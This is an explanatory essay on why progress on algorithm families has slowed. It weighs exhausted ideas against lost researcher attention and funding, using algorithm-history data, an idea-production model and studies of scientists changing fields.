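# Why algorithmic fields stall: lost research attention or exhausted ideas

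## What does it mean for an algorithmic field to stall, and what could explain it?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a precisely stated problem, such as putting a list in order or finding the shortest route between two points on a map. Most problems have several algorithms, and the better ones need fewer steps. Since the 1940s computer scientists have found better and better ones, sometimes so much better that a calculation no computer could previously finish became routine. For many of the older and best-studied problems, though, improvements now come rarely or have stopped. One possible explanation, exhaustion, is that the good ideas have run out, or that the remaining ones are small or very hard to find. Another, attention, is that researchers and money went elsewhere or never came.

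The main evidence of a slowdown comes from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to reconstruct the history of 113 algorithm families. A family is all the algorithms that solve one defined problem. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, both belong to the family for sorting by comparison, which has 18 members. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved at average rates above 1,000% a year. In the 1970s, 34% of the families that then existed gained a faster algorithm, and the share fell in later decades. It was down to 7% by the 2010s, according to *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a master's thesis that Thompson supervised and that covers the same families.

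Comparing the speed of algorithms requires a measure that does not depend on the computer running them. Sherry and Thompson used asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps grows as the input gets large. Suppose an algorithm takes 0.5(n² + n) steps to put n filenames in alphabetical order, or 500,500 steps for a thousand names. As n grows, the n² term becomes much larger than the n term, so computer scientists drop the n term and the constant 0.5 and write O(n²). Doubling the length of the list then roughly quadruples the number of steps.

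The maximum subarray problem is an example of a family's history measured this way. The task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes O(n³) steps. Within two years he had a method that takes O(n²), and Shamos had one that takes O(n log n), where log n is a slowly growing factor, about 20 for a list of a million. In 1982 Kadane reduced it to O(n). For a million numbers, ignoring constants, the total improvement is from a billion billion steps to a million.

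Nobody can improve on Kadane's running time, because any correct algorithm has to read every number at least once. This argument is a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm for a problem can use fewer than a stated number of steps.

A stall is a long period in which the best known method for a problem improves little or not at all. By that definition, the maximum subarray family has been stalled for more than forty years. It would be odd to call this a failure. The term describes only the lack of improvement, not its cause. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) wants a similarly neutral description of parts of fundamental physics that have gone a long time without new experimental results. But his definition attributes stagnation to outside constraints on scientists who are doing their best. That would assume too much about algorithms, because whether anyone is still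 trying to improve them is part of the dispute.

It is also normal for an algorithm family to go a long time without improving. After its first algorithm, the average family in the MIT data gained only 1.44 improvements, over a period of up to eight decades. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), MIT's summary of the study, contrasts this with computer hardware, which improved smoothly while algorithms improved in big, rare jumps. A decade without improvement on one problem is therefore weak evidence of a stall, but the decline across the whole set of families is stronger evidence.

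### What the count leaves out

Dropping constant factors looks like the most worrying shortcut, because an algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slower in practice if its constant factor is huge. Sherry and Thompson checked this by rebuilding full step counts, constants included, from the original papers. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and the improvement was nearly the same with or without the constants. The other 35% went unchecked, and they concede that the most complicated algorithms, whose steps are the hardest to count, are also the most likely to have large constants.

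The bigger omission is that the count covers only exact, worst-case, one-processor methods. It leaves out approximate algorithms, heuristics (methods that usually work well but come with no guarantee), parallel algorithms, quantum algorithms and savings in memory. For some problems, the useful progress happened in these areas. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, and every known exact algorithm for it takes exponential time. Gordon compares exponential growth to guessing the combination of a lock, which is easy with one dial and hopeless with fifty. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exact solution for one instance with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. Yet a method that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one can handle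 up to 100,000 stops in minutes.

When Sherry and Thompson calculate growth rates, they count a family's move from one exponential running time to a smaller one as no effective improvement. This is reasonable because the computation was impractical before and still is. But some families in the "little or no improvement" half may therefore have seen real mathematical progress that never became usable.

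The choice of problems matters too. A family entered the data only if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper addressed it directly. How finely to divide the families is also a judgement call. An earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, had 128 families, 30% of which were improved in the 1970s. The decline has the same shape in both versions, so the finding does not depend on the exact list, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

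Sherry and Thompson offer three possible causes of the decline and do not choose between them. Some algorithms may already have been optimal. The easy innovations may have been "fished-out", a term they take from the economics of research, leaving ideas that are harder to find or worth less. Approximate algorithms may also have drawn researchers away, although they point out that slow progress on exact algorithms could instead have pushed researchers into approximation. For the half of families that barely improved, they add a fourth possible cause, that some had received little attention.

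### Exhausted ideas

"The ideas ran out" can mean three quite different things, and they differ in what more work would buy.

The strictest form of exhaustion is a proven limit, and sorting is the standard example. Three items have six possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and the worst case requires at least three comparisons. The same argument for n items gives a minimum that grows as n log n. Merge sort achieves that growth rate, so more research cannot produce a comparison-based sorting algorithm whose worst-case number of comparisons grows more slowly.

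Liu looked up the best lower bound for each of the 113 stalled families and found that 64% were already optimal. Another 15% had a remaining gap that the thesis treats as small. This strongly supports the exhaustion explanation, but there are reasons to discount it a little.

About 15% of the lower bounds depend on a widely believed but unproved conjecture, usually P ≠ NP, under which some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Liu counts the travelling salesman problem and its many relatives as optimal on this basis. But P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for them (those whose running time grows like a fixed power of n), so a faster exponential algorithm could still exist.

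The "small gap" category is also broad. It includes any possible speed-up that grows more slowly than n, so a family in it could still be sped up by a factor of √n, which is a thousandfold for an input of size one million.

Lower bounds also depend on what an algorithm is allowed to do. The limit on sorting holds in what Aalto University's course notes call the "comparisons only model", where an algorithm may learn about the items only by comparing them. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, an algorithm can count how often each value occurs and finish in O(n) steps. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the problem has changed to one where the algorithm can use the values themselves.

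A rough calculation suggests that proven limits can't account for the decline on their own. Seven per cent of 113 families is about eight. If the 64% that Liu classes as optimal had no room to improve, those eight improvements came from the other 41 or so, a rate of about 20% for the decade. The comparable rate in the 1970s was at least 34%, and higher if some families were already optimal by then. So progress seems to have slowed even among families not classed as optimal. Some of those 41 may also be optimal without anyone having proved it yet, in which case limits could explain more of the decline.

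Edit distance is the problem of finding the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA sequences. An O(n²) algorithm has existed since 1968. In 2015, two teams showed that essentially nothing faster is possible, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. During the 47 years in between, the stall could have reflected a hard limit, a missing idea or a lack of interest, and an observer could not have told which from the running times alone.

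A second kind of exhaustion occurs when the known methods reach their limit, even though the problem may still allow a better algorithm. Researchers can sometimes prove such a limit, as Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did in 2018 for the approaches to matrix multiplication known at the time. More often they learn of it when each refinement gains less than the one before. Further effort along the same lines then gains almost nothing, while one new technique can restart the field. One example is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying a sequence of matrices that takes the fewest operations. Checking every order takes exponential time. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, a general technique from the 1950s that builds a solution from solutions to smaller pieces, reduced this to O(n³) when Godbole applied it in 1973. The next big improvement,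 to O(n log n), needed a different idea, from the geometry of cutting polygons into triangles.

Progress can also get harder without reaching any limit, which is closest to what "fished-out" suggests. Improvements still exist and the old methods still find them, but each takes more work than the last or delivers less. The field can then look stalled when it is only making less progress for the same effort. Doubling the number of researchers would help, though by less than it once did.

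### Lost attention

A field can also lose attention in several ways, the simplest being that researchers leave for another topic. Sherry and Thompson raise the possibility that approximation algorithms drew researchers away, and the timing partly fits. Li and colleagues, studying 118 problems from the same line of research, found that progress on exact algorithms for a single processor peaked in the 1970s and progress on parallel algorithms in the 1980s, while approximation algorithms are still growing. But in each decade since the 1970s, approximation improved results for only about 8% to 12% of the problems, so if researchers did move there, they found steady progress rather than a second boom. Sixty of the 118 problems had no approximation algorithms, in some cases because the problem has a yes-or-no answer and there is no obvious way to approximate it. Testing this explanation would require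 data on what researchers worked on over time, which these figures don't measure.

Invariant theory is a better-documented case of researchers leaving a field. It studies expressions that keep their value when the variables of a polynomial are changed in certain ways, such as b² − 4ac in school algebra. It was a busy, heavily computational subject in the nineteenth century, until David Hilbert settled its central questions with abstract arguments and most people left. Fisher (1967), in *The Last Invariant Theorists*, studied the careers of those who remained and treated the subject's fate as a social matter. On this view, a specialty needs an audience and successors as well as open problems. Rival groups of mathematicians argued about whether the work was too hard or too dull, and the argument ended when one of the groups disappeared.

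Kung and Rota (1984) described invariant theory as once again at the forefront of mathematics after being "pronounced dead at the turn of the century". Its revival supports the attention explanation, since there was evidently plenty left to find. But Kung and Rota also say that modern algebra developed while the subject was dormant and supplied the tools for the revival, so the people who left may have been right that the old methods were exhausted. Because the case fits both explanations, it is weak evidence for either one.

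A field can also lose funding. In the United States, theoretical computer science long depended on one small programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. *Crisis in Theory Funding* (Barak, 2005) noted that this was the only NSF programme devoted to the subject, including algorithms. The following year, *theory at nsf* (2006), a post on the same blog, reported that no general NSF programme in core theoretical computer science was accepting new solicitations. A field with one main funder is more vulnerable to such decisions than a field with many. But the share of algorithm families improving had been falling since the 1980s, so a funding squeeze in 2005 could have deepened the decline but not started it.

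Money can also shift between fields for reasons unrelated to whether their algorithmic problems still have room to improve. For example, Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the White House budget proposal of May 2025 would have cut the NSF by 55.8% while holding artificial intelligence and quantum research at the previous year's level. This was only a request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, the Senate Appropriations Committee answered in July 2025 with a bill that would keep the agency close to its existing budget, at $9.0 billion.

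The remaining possibility is that the problem is neglected, meaning that it is open and few people have seriously worked on it, however hard it may be. The MIT data are poorly suited to finding neglected problems, because a problem that reached a textbook has usually had a good deal of attention already. Liu similarly argues that textbook problems are probably closer to finished than algorithmic problems in general, so the 64% figure should not be extended to all of computer science.

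Even the textbook sample shows signs of neglect. For more than half of the families, the best lower bound in Liu's table is a trivial one, such as the time needed to read the input. Often that is enough, because an algorithm already matches it. In other cases, Liu says, researchers have done little work on the lower bound. Where the only known bound is trivial and no algorithm matches it, nobody can say whether a better algorithm or a better lower bound can be found, or how hard anyone has looked for either.

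### Chance

Some stalls may be due to chance rather than lost attention or exhausted ideas. If breakthroughs are rare and arrive more or less at random, some problems will go decades without one even while attention and the supply of ideas stay constant. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tested a version of this on 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being settled each year, however long it has been open, so the average wait is a century.

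They acknowledge that this result is weak, since several other distributions fitted about as well, the list probably misses many conjectures that were settled quickly, and growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern. Large improvements in algorithms are similarly rare, though. Sherry and Thompson found that between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best algorithm took O(n²) steps had on average a 0.5% chance per year of moving to O(n). At that rate, a long period without progress on one problem is weak evidence of anything. Luck is a much worse explanation for the whole field, where the share of families improving in a decade fell from about a third to 7%, because dozens of mostly separate problems would have had to be unlucky at the same time.

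## How would each explanation show up in a simple model of research?

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and lost attention and exhausted ideas enter it in different places. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and apply it to software as well:

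growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency. For an algorithm family, it could be the inverse of the number of steps the best known algorithm needs, so A doubles when the number of steps halves. The growth rate of A is its proportional change per year, or (1/A) dA/dt. I is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The Greek letters are constants that differ between fields.

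Theta (θ) sets the overall scale. Fields where progress comes easily have a high θ.

Beta (β) measures how quickly improvement gets harder as the field advances. If β = 0, A drops out of the equation and growth depends only on effort. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same researchers produce. In this model, the exhaustion explanation means that β is well above zero and A is already high, while the attention explanation means that research effort, I, has fallen.

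Lambda (λ) measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives duplication as a reason why λ may be less than 1, since two teams can spend a year finding the same thing.

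Economists often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the left side of the equation is constant, so on the right side the effects of rising A and rising I must cancel. They cancel when A grows r times as fast as effort, so in steady growth r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. Estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. That value is also the threshold that matters in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, where AI systems do the research on AI.

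Measuring A is awkward for algorithms because the gain from a better growth rate increases with input size. Ignoring constants, going from n² steps to n log n makes an algorithm about 100 times as efficient on a thousand items and 50,000 times as efficient on a million. Any fitted β therefore depends on the input size the analyst picks.

### Two fields with the same stall

Two imaginary fields both have λ = 1. Each starts at A = 1 with 100 researchers and grows 20% a year, so each researcher contributes 0.2 percentage points of growth.

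In the abandoned field, β is 0 and 75 of the 100 researchers leave. The remaining 25 produce growth of 5% a year. In the exhausted field, β is 1 and all 100 researchers stay. After 15 years A has reached 4, so they produce a quarter of their original growth, which is also 5% a year.

These fields grow at the same rate, but we can distinguish them by their research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by research effort. It is still 0.2 points per researcher in the abandoned field, but it has fallen by three quarters, to 0.05, in the exhausted one. Mixed cases fall in between. If A doubles in a field with β = 1 and half the researchers leave, growth halves twice and also ends at 5%, but research productivity falls by only half.

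Now suppose a funder brings both stalled fields up to 400 researchers:

| | Abandoned field (β = 0) | Exhausted field (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled position | 25 researchers, 5% growth | 100 researchers, A = 4, 5% growth |
| 400 researchers, λ = 1 | 80%, and it lasts | 20%, sinking to 5% once A reaches 16 |
| 400 researchers, λ = 0.5 | 20%, and it lasts | 10%, sinking to 5% once A reaches 8 |

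Part of the gap in the λ = 1 row arises because the two fields' staffs grow by different proportions. Going to 400 researchers multiplies the abandoned field's staff by 16 but the exhausted field's by only 4. If each field had quadrupled its staff, both would have jumped from 5% to 20%. This follows from the Jones law, in which the immediate proportional response to extra effort depends only on λ. So a burst of progress after new researchers arrive doesn't prove that the field had plenty of ideas left.

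The two explanations differ in how long the burst lasts. The exhausted field takes 15 years to sink from 20% back to 5%, so the funder would have good reason to be pleased for several years. By the end, four times the effort has made A four times as large, as r = 1 implies.

With λ = 0.5, the fields respond less and the gap between them narrows. In the abandoned field, 400 researchers produce 20% growth, or 0.05 points each, down from 0.2 when there were 25 of them. Nothing has become harder to find, since β is 0, but research productivity has fallen by three quarters because the researchers get in each other's way.

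A cleaner test is to bring a field back to the number of researchers it once had and compare its growth then and now. Effort is the same in both cases, so λ cancels out, and any shortfall in growth comes from β, assuming θ hasn't changed.

Economic data rarely allow this comparison, because effort and efficiency tend to rise together. Erdil and colleagues give the example of US productivity and the number of US researchers, which had a correlation of 0.974 from 1948 to 2014. The 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three uncorrelated ones would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes the same difficulty and uses λ = 3/4, which would put the two fields above at 40% and about 14%.

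A field with a high β doesn't have to stall, either, if effort grows fast enough. Jones gives the example of computer chips, where the number of transistors per chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades while research effort rose 18-fold. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold too. If effort had stayed flat, the chip industry would have looked stalled. This makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because when ideas are getting harder to find, a field can slow down just because it stops adding researchers, even if it loses none.

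The Jones law also has no ceiling. In the exhausted field, A keeps rising forever, by a smaller percentage each year. Representing a proven limit requires a separate rule that sets growth to zero, whether the field has 400 researchers or 400,000. The maximum subarray problem has been at its proven limit since 1982. A field whose known methods have run out is harder to represent, because β would have to rise steeply near the limit of those methods and drop when somebody found a new technique. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI research and allows both exponents to change over time, which is more realistic but makes them even harder to estimate.

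### How one explanation can pass for the other

So far, the number of researchers has changed for reasons outside the model. In practice, people choose what to work on partly by how well the work is going, so effort both affects progress and responds to expected progress. Economists call effort that responds in this way endogenous.

Ekerdt and Wu (2026) give a formal version in the appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. In their model, anyone qualified can enter research, so researchers' pay must equal the value of the extra ideas that one more researcher would find. If ideas get harder to find while their value and the pay in other jobs stay the same, some researchers will leave. When λ is below 1, this reduces duplication, and people stop leaving once an extra researcher is again worth the pay.

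This can make the productivity test fail completely. Suppose β = 1 and λ = 0.5, and the field again starts with 100 researchers and 20% growth. When A doubles, 100 researchers would produce only 10% growth, so people leave. When 25 are left, growth is 5% and each researcher contributes 0.2 percentage points, the same as at the start. These figures exactly match those of the abandoned field in the first example. An analyst with perfect data on staff and growth at both dates would conclude that the field lacked only people. But if the original 100 researchers came back, growth would reach only 10% in this field, while the abandoned field would return to 20%.

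Endogenous effort can also mislead in a growing field. Suppose a tool from elsewhere makes a problem easier and researchers rush in. Progress and the number of researchers rise together, and the analyst credits the new researchers with progress that the tool caused. This makes the estimate of λ too high and encourages the belief that more people would revive any stalled field. If funders instead give more money to important problems because they are stuck, effort rises while progress falls, and adding researchers looks useless.

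Erdil and colleagues accept that their estimate for a chess engine could be too high or too low for this reason. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing research effort, but they couldn't find one. For an algorithmic field, a budget cut made for unrelated political reasons might qualify.

The quality of researchers matters as well as their number. Suppose the best researchers leave the abandoned field first, and the 25 who stay are on average half as productive as the original group. Growth falls to 2.5%. Growth per researcher halves even though β is still 0, so anyone who looked only at the number of researchers would wrongly conclude that ideas were running out.

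In an earlier draft, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that something similar happened across US research, but through expansion rather than departures. The number of researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, largely because many more people went to college, and average ability fell by about 49%. They infer ability from earnings, so the exact figure depends a good deal on their model. Taken at face value, it nearly halves the β implied by the US productivity record, so the decline in average ability may explain a large part of why ideas seemed to get harder to find.

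Their patent data support the same conclusion. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu point out that newer inventors may gain less from experience because there is now more to learn first. If so, the decline is partly a kind of exhaustion, because the extra learning comes from earlier progress.

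The strongest researchers may not be the first to leave. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, people who moved out of research earned less than those who stayed. If weaker researchers leave a problem first, the bias reverses. Those who remain are better than average, so growth per researcher holds up and an exhausted field looks as if it only lacks researchers. But these data cover people who left research altogether. A strong algorithms researcher who gets bored with one problem can switch to another and would still count as a researcher.

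Finally, the analyst may count the wrong people. Suppose three quarters of the researchers working on the abandoned field's problem leave, but the only available figure is the number of authors in a broader subject, such as graph algorithms, which stays constant. Growth per counted author drops by three quarters, and the field looks exhausted. The exhausted field can just as easily look abandoned. If its 100 researchers continue the same work but 75 of them start publishing under a newer label, the count falls to 25.

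There may be no correct way to decide which researchers to count. Erdil and colleagues say that for chess engines, one could defend counting only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count can grow much faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing. Spending is also an imperfect measure of research, because part of any increase goes to higher prices for the same work.

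Contributions from outside a field are even harder to count. Erdil and colleagues quote the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who wanted to study the falling price of light but dropped the idea because they couldn't assemble a record of all the relevant research, which spanned generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Algorithms present the same problem on a smaller scale. The O(n log n) method for matrix chain multiplication drew on the geometry of polygons, so a count of people working on matrix chains would leave out the geometers.

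### How long a silence can luck explain?

Most algorithm families improve in rare jumps, not smoothly as in the two-field example. Suppose improvements to a problem arrive at random, once every 20 years on average, and neither effort nor the supply of ideas changes. The probability of no improvement is then e^(−1), or 37%, over 20 years and e^(−2), or about 14%, over 40 years. Among 113 families with this rate, about 15 would go 40 years without an improvement by chance alone. Someone who picks out the quietest families in hindsight will therefore find some long stalls that are due only to chance.

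Jones describes a version of his law that suits such fields. Efficiency rises in steps that each multiply A by the same factor, and effort and β determine how often the steps occur. If growth falls from 20% to 5%, steps occur a quarter as often, so an average wait of 20 years becomes 80. The probability of going 20 years without a step is then 78%, and the probability of going 40 years without one is 61%.

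Forty years without an advance are therefore about four and a half times as likely if the rate of advances has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level as if it hasn't changed. Such a gap is reasonable evidence of a real slowdown, but it doesn't help identify the cause, because it is equally likely whether researchers left or ideas got harder to find.

Seeing more improvements would help, but an observer would need many of them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many random steps an observer must see to tell a constant rate from one that changes by a fixed proportion with every step. If each step changes the rate by about 10%, the formula gives roughly 15 steps for a 5% chance of error in either direction, even for an observer who already knows the original rate. The paper considers accelerating progress, but for changes this small the calculation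 is almost the same for a slowdown. The average algorithm family has had fewer than two improvements, so no single family's record is likely to be long enough.

Pooling many problems gets around the shortage of improvements, but it again raises the question of how to measure effort. Hisano and Sornette, for example, fitted a model to mathematical conjectures in which each has a constant yearly chance of being solved. Over the period they studied, the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they use as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If mathematicians spread themselves evenly across conjectures, the number working on each one barely changed, and β = 0 would predict a constant chance. If they crowded onto the famous ones, those conjectures got more effort over time without becoming any more likely to be solved,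 which could mean that they were getting harder or that the extra mathematicians were duplicating each other's work.

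## Do researchers leave because progress slows, or does progress slow because they leave?

Knowing that researchers left before progress slowed is not enough to separate cause from effect, because researchers choose topics by what they expect to find. Suppose half the researchers in a field leave in 1990 and improvements stop in 1995. A doctoral student who picks a topic in 1990 needs it to produce results for several years. If she and her adviser think the good ideas will run out before she finishes, she will pick something else. Exhausted ideas would then have caused both the departures and the slowdown, even though the departures came first.

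The dates can also mislead in the opposite direction. A professor with a permanent job can lose interest in a problem and still count as a member of the field until retirement. If careers last 35 years, ages are evenly spread and a field stops attracting newcomers, about half its members will still be there 17 years later. Progress may slow long before the headcount falls much, and an analyst would then wrongly conclude that people left because progress had slowed.

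To tell which causes which, economists look for changes in research effort that are unrelated to the field's remaining ideas, such as a politically motivated budget cut or the death of a leading scientist. They compare the affected fields with similar unaffected ones, before and after the event. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that would have happened to both groups anyway. Most of these studies cover the life sciences, which have unusually good records of who worked on what and who paid for it.

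### Deaths, budget cuts and an influx of mathematicians

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age was 61, and 41% died suddenly. A sudden death is unlikely to have much to do with how many ideas the field has left.

Azoulay and his co-authors took each paper that one of these stars had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software to collect other papers with similar keywords and wording. This gave 3,076 small subfields, averaging 76 papers each when the star died. They matched these subfields with 31,142 others built the same way around papers by stars who lived.

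Publishing in the affected subfields peaked about two years before the star scientist died and then declined. The comparison subfields followed the same curve but declined faster. Without that comparison, the decline might have looked like an effect of the death. Relative to the comparison subfields, the affected subfields published about 5.2% more papers after the death, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

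That small total combines two opposing changes. The star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The outsiders' gain was larger in absolute terms because the co-authors had previously produced only about 11% of the subfield's papers. The gain was also concentrated in influential work. Outsiders published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. All of their growth came from papers that cited nothing from the existing subfield.

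This fits poorly with the simplest version of either explanation. The subfields still had good ideas to find and hadn't lost researchers, but they lacked people with a different approach. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept such people out by controlling grants or journals, and think that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter them. An algorithmic field could stall in the same way if it had plenty of researchers but they all kept refining one method. New ideas would then seem scarce even if good ones remained.

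A field may even slow down because too many people join it. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), a review of the pressures on science, describes Chu and Evans's argument that new ideas in very large fields get lost among the many papers published each year, while citations keep going to the same established works. But citations measure attention, and an algorithm that needs fewer steps is better even if nobody cites it.

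Funding cuts are a more direct test because they can reduce effort across a whole field. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They identified narrow fields where federal research funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40%, and gave evidence that these cuts were unrelated to the fields' technological opportunities. Researchers in these fields published about 15% fewer papers than researchers in fields without such cuts. The decline was mainly in basic research and highly cited work, and it occurred among researchers who had no recent grant.

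Their total funding fell by only 14%, because private money replaced part of what the government had withdrawn. So the number of papers fell roughly in proportion to funding. But the private money also changed what people produced. Affected researchers became about twice as likely to be inventors on a patent, and the additional patents tended to be of lower quality. Some work may therefore have moved out of papers and into a less public form, so the proportional fall doesn't establish that λ = 1, meaning that halving effort halves progress. The paper count also comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature that would miss most work on algorithms.

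A much larger funding cut hit fields closer to computing. After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense was one of the main funders of American university research, and the most important one in the physical sciences and engineering. Political pressure reduced this funding by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs declined afterwards, as did research output. Scientists who had held military funding early in their careers were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many of them went into industry. This fits the attention explanation, because researchers left after losing funding rather than because progress had slowed, and output fell.

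By contrast, the collapse of the Soviet Union sent researchers into a field, mathematics, that has much more in common with algorithms than medicine does. Nearly 10% of Soviet mathematicians emigrated, according to *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"* (2013), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Those who came to the United States were concentrated in certain specialties, and Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved away from the specialties that received the most newcomers.

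In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. More of them also moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing.

More people were competing for the same theorems, jobs and journal pages in these specialties, but nothing suggests that the theorems had suddenly run out. To an individual mathematician, though, a crowded field feels much like an exhausted one, because in both a year of work brings less reward than it used to. If people leave crowded fields, they will probably leave exhausted ones too. This is good, though indirect, evidence that slow progress drives researchers away.

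It also complicates plans to revive a field by sending people into it. Some researchers already there may leave, so that total effort grows by less than the newcomers add.

### What it costs to move

If changing topics took no effort, researchers would leave as soon as another topic looked slightly better, and many would leave whenever progress slowed. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how hard it is to change. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but sometimes it sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and asks for applications. Myers measured how similar each of these topics was to a scientist's earlier work, and how similarity and money affected whether the scientist applied.

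Scientists needed about four times as much expected grant funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. *The elasticity of science* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post that reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study, gives this as an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The average next project and those one standard deviation either side of it are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a monkey vaccine against a relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. A virologist would regard all of these as the same line of work.

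Similarity also influenced who applied much more than money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

The fourfold figure may overstate the cost of getting scientists to switch topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these calls to fill gaps, meaning areas of science with no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those areas because they looked unpromising, in which case part of the price compensates them for taking on a poor topic. Paying it may still be worthwhile, since Myers also found signs that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists. But a funder who revives a neglected area this way could easily attribute the success to the topic when it was due to the scientists.

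A 2025 study in *Nature* by Hill and colleagues found that scientists who move to a different research community have less success publishing and receive fewer citations, a pattern known as the pivot penalty. This is probably because their expertise, reputation and contacts are tied to their old community.

Even students, who have little reputation to lose, face a penalty for changing fields. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from that of their previous degree. The average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, about the same effect as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

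Applicants who changed field and were admitted also took longer to graduate. At any given time, a student who had made an average-sized change was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had stayed in the same field. Students who changed field published about as much as the others and received about as many citations. They had weaker grades when they applied, and although Xiang and colleagues adjust for this, they may also differ in ways that a university's records don't capture. Still, the penalty at this stage looks small compared with the cost Myers estimated for established scientists.

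A field in trouble probably loses its future students well before it loses its professors. Because switching fields is hard, lost attention also lasts. Once the people who know the techniques have retired, a newcomer has to learn them without much help, and the field can stay empty even if it has become promising again. Even so, research effort follows opportunity to some extent. Myers cites work by Bhattacharya and Packalen, who found that biomedical scientists as a group move towards areas where research is becoming more fertile.

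### How much of this carries over to algorithms?

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, citing the very small teams in pure mathematics as one reason. Research on algorithms often has small teams too, so a single death or departure could leave nobody to carry on a line of work. But outsiders may also have less of an establishment to fear.

The difficulty of switching problems probably differs even more between medicine and algorithms. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, while someone who designs algorithms on paper has no comparable equipment to replace. Specialised knowledge of algorithms still takes years to acquire, but a researcher who moves from one graph problem to another can keep most of it. Switching between neighbouring algorithmic problems should therefore be much easier than switching between diseases.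 If so, algorithms researchers will leave a problem sooner when it stops yielding results, and a fall in effort on a single problem is more likely to be caused by slow progress than it would be in medicine.

By the same reasoning, a funding cut may do less immediate harm to algorithms than to laboratory science. A theorist with a salary can keep thinking without a grant. Grants often pay for students and postdoctoral researchers, so the damage would come later, when there are fewer trained people to replace those who retire.

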